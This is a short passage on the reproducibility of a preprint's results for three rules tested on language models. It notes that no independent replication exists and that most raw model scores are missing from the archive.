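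No independent group appears to have replicated the results for the three rules. Others can check the published code and numerical summaries, but the preprint's archive leaves out most of the language models' raw scores, so repeating the experiments in full would require running the models again.
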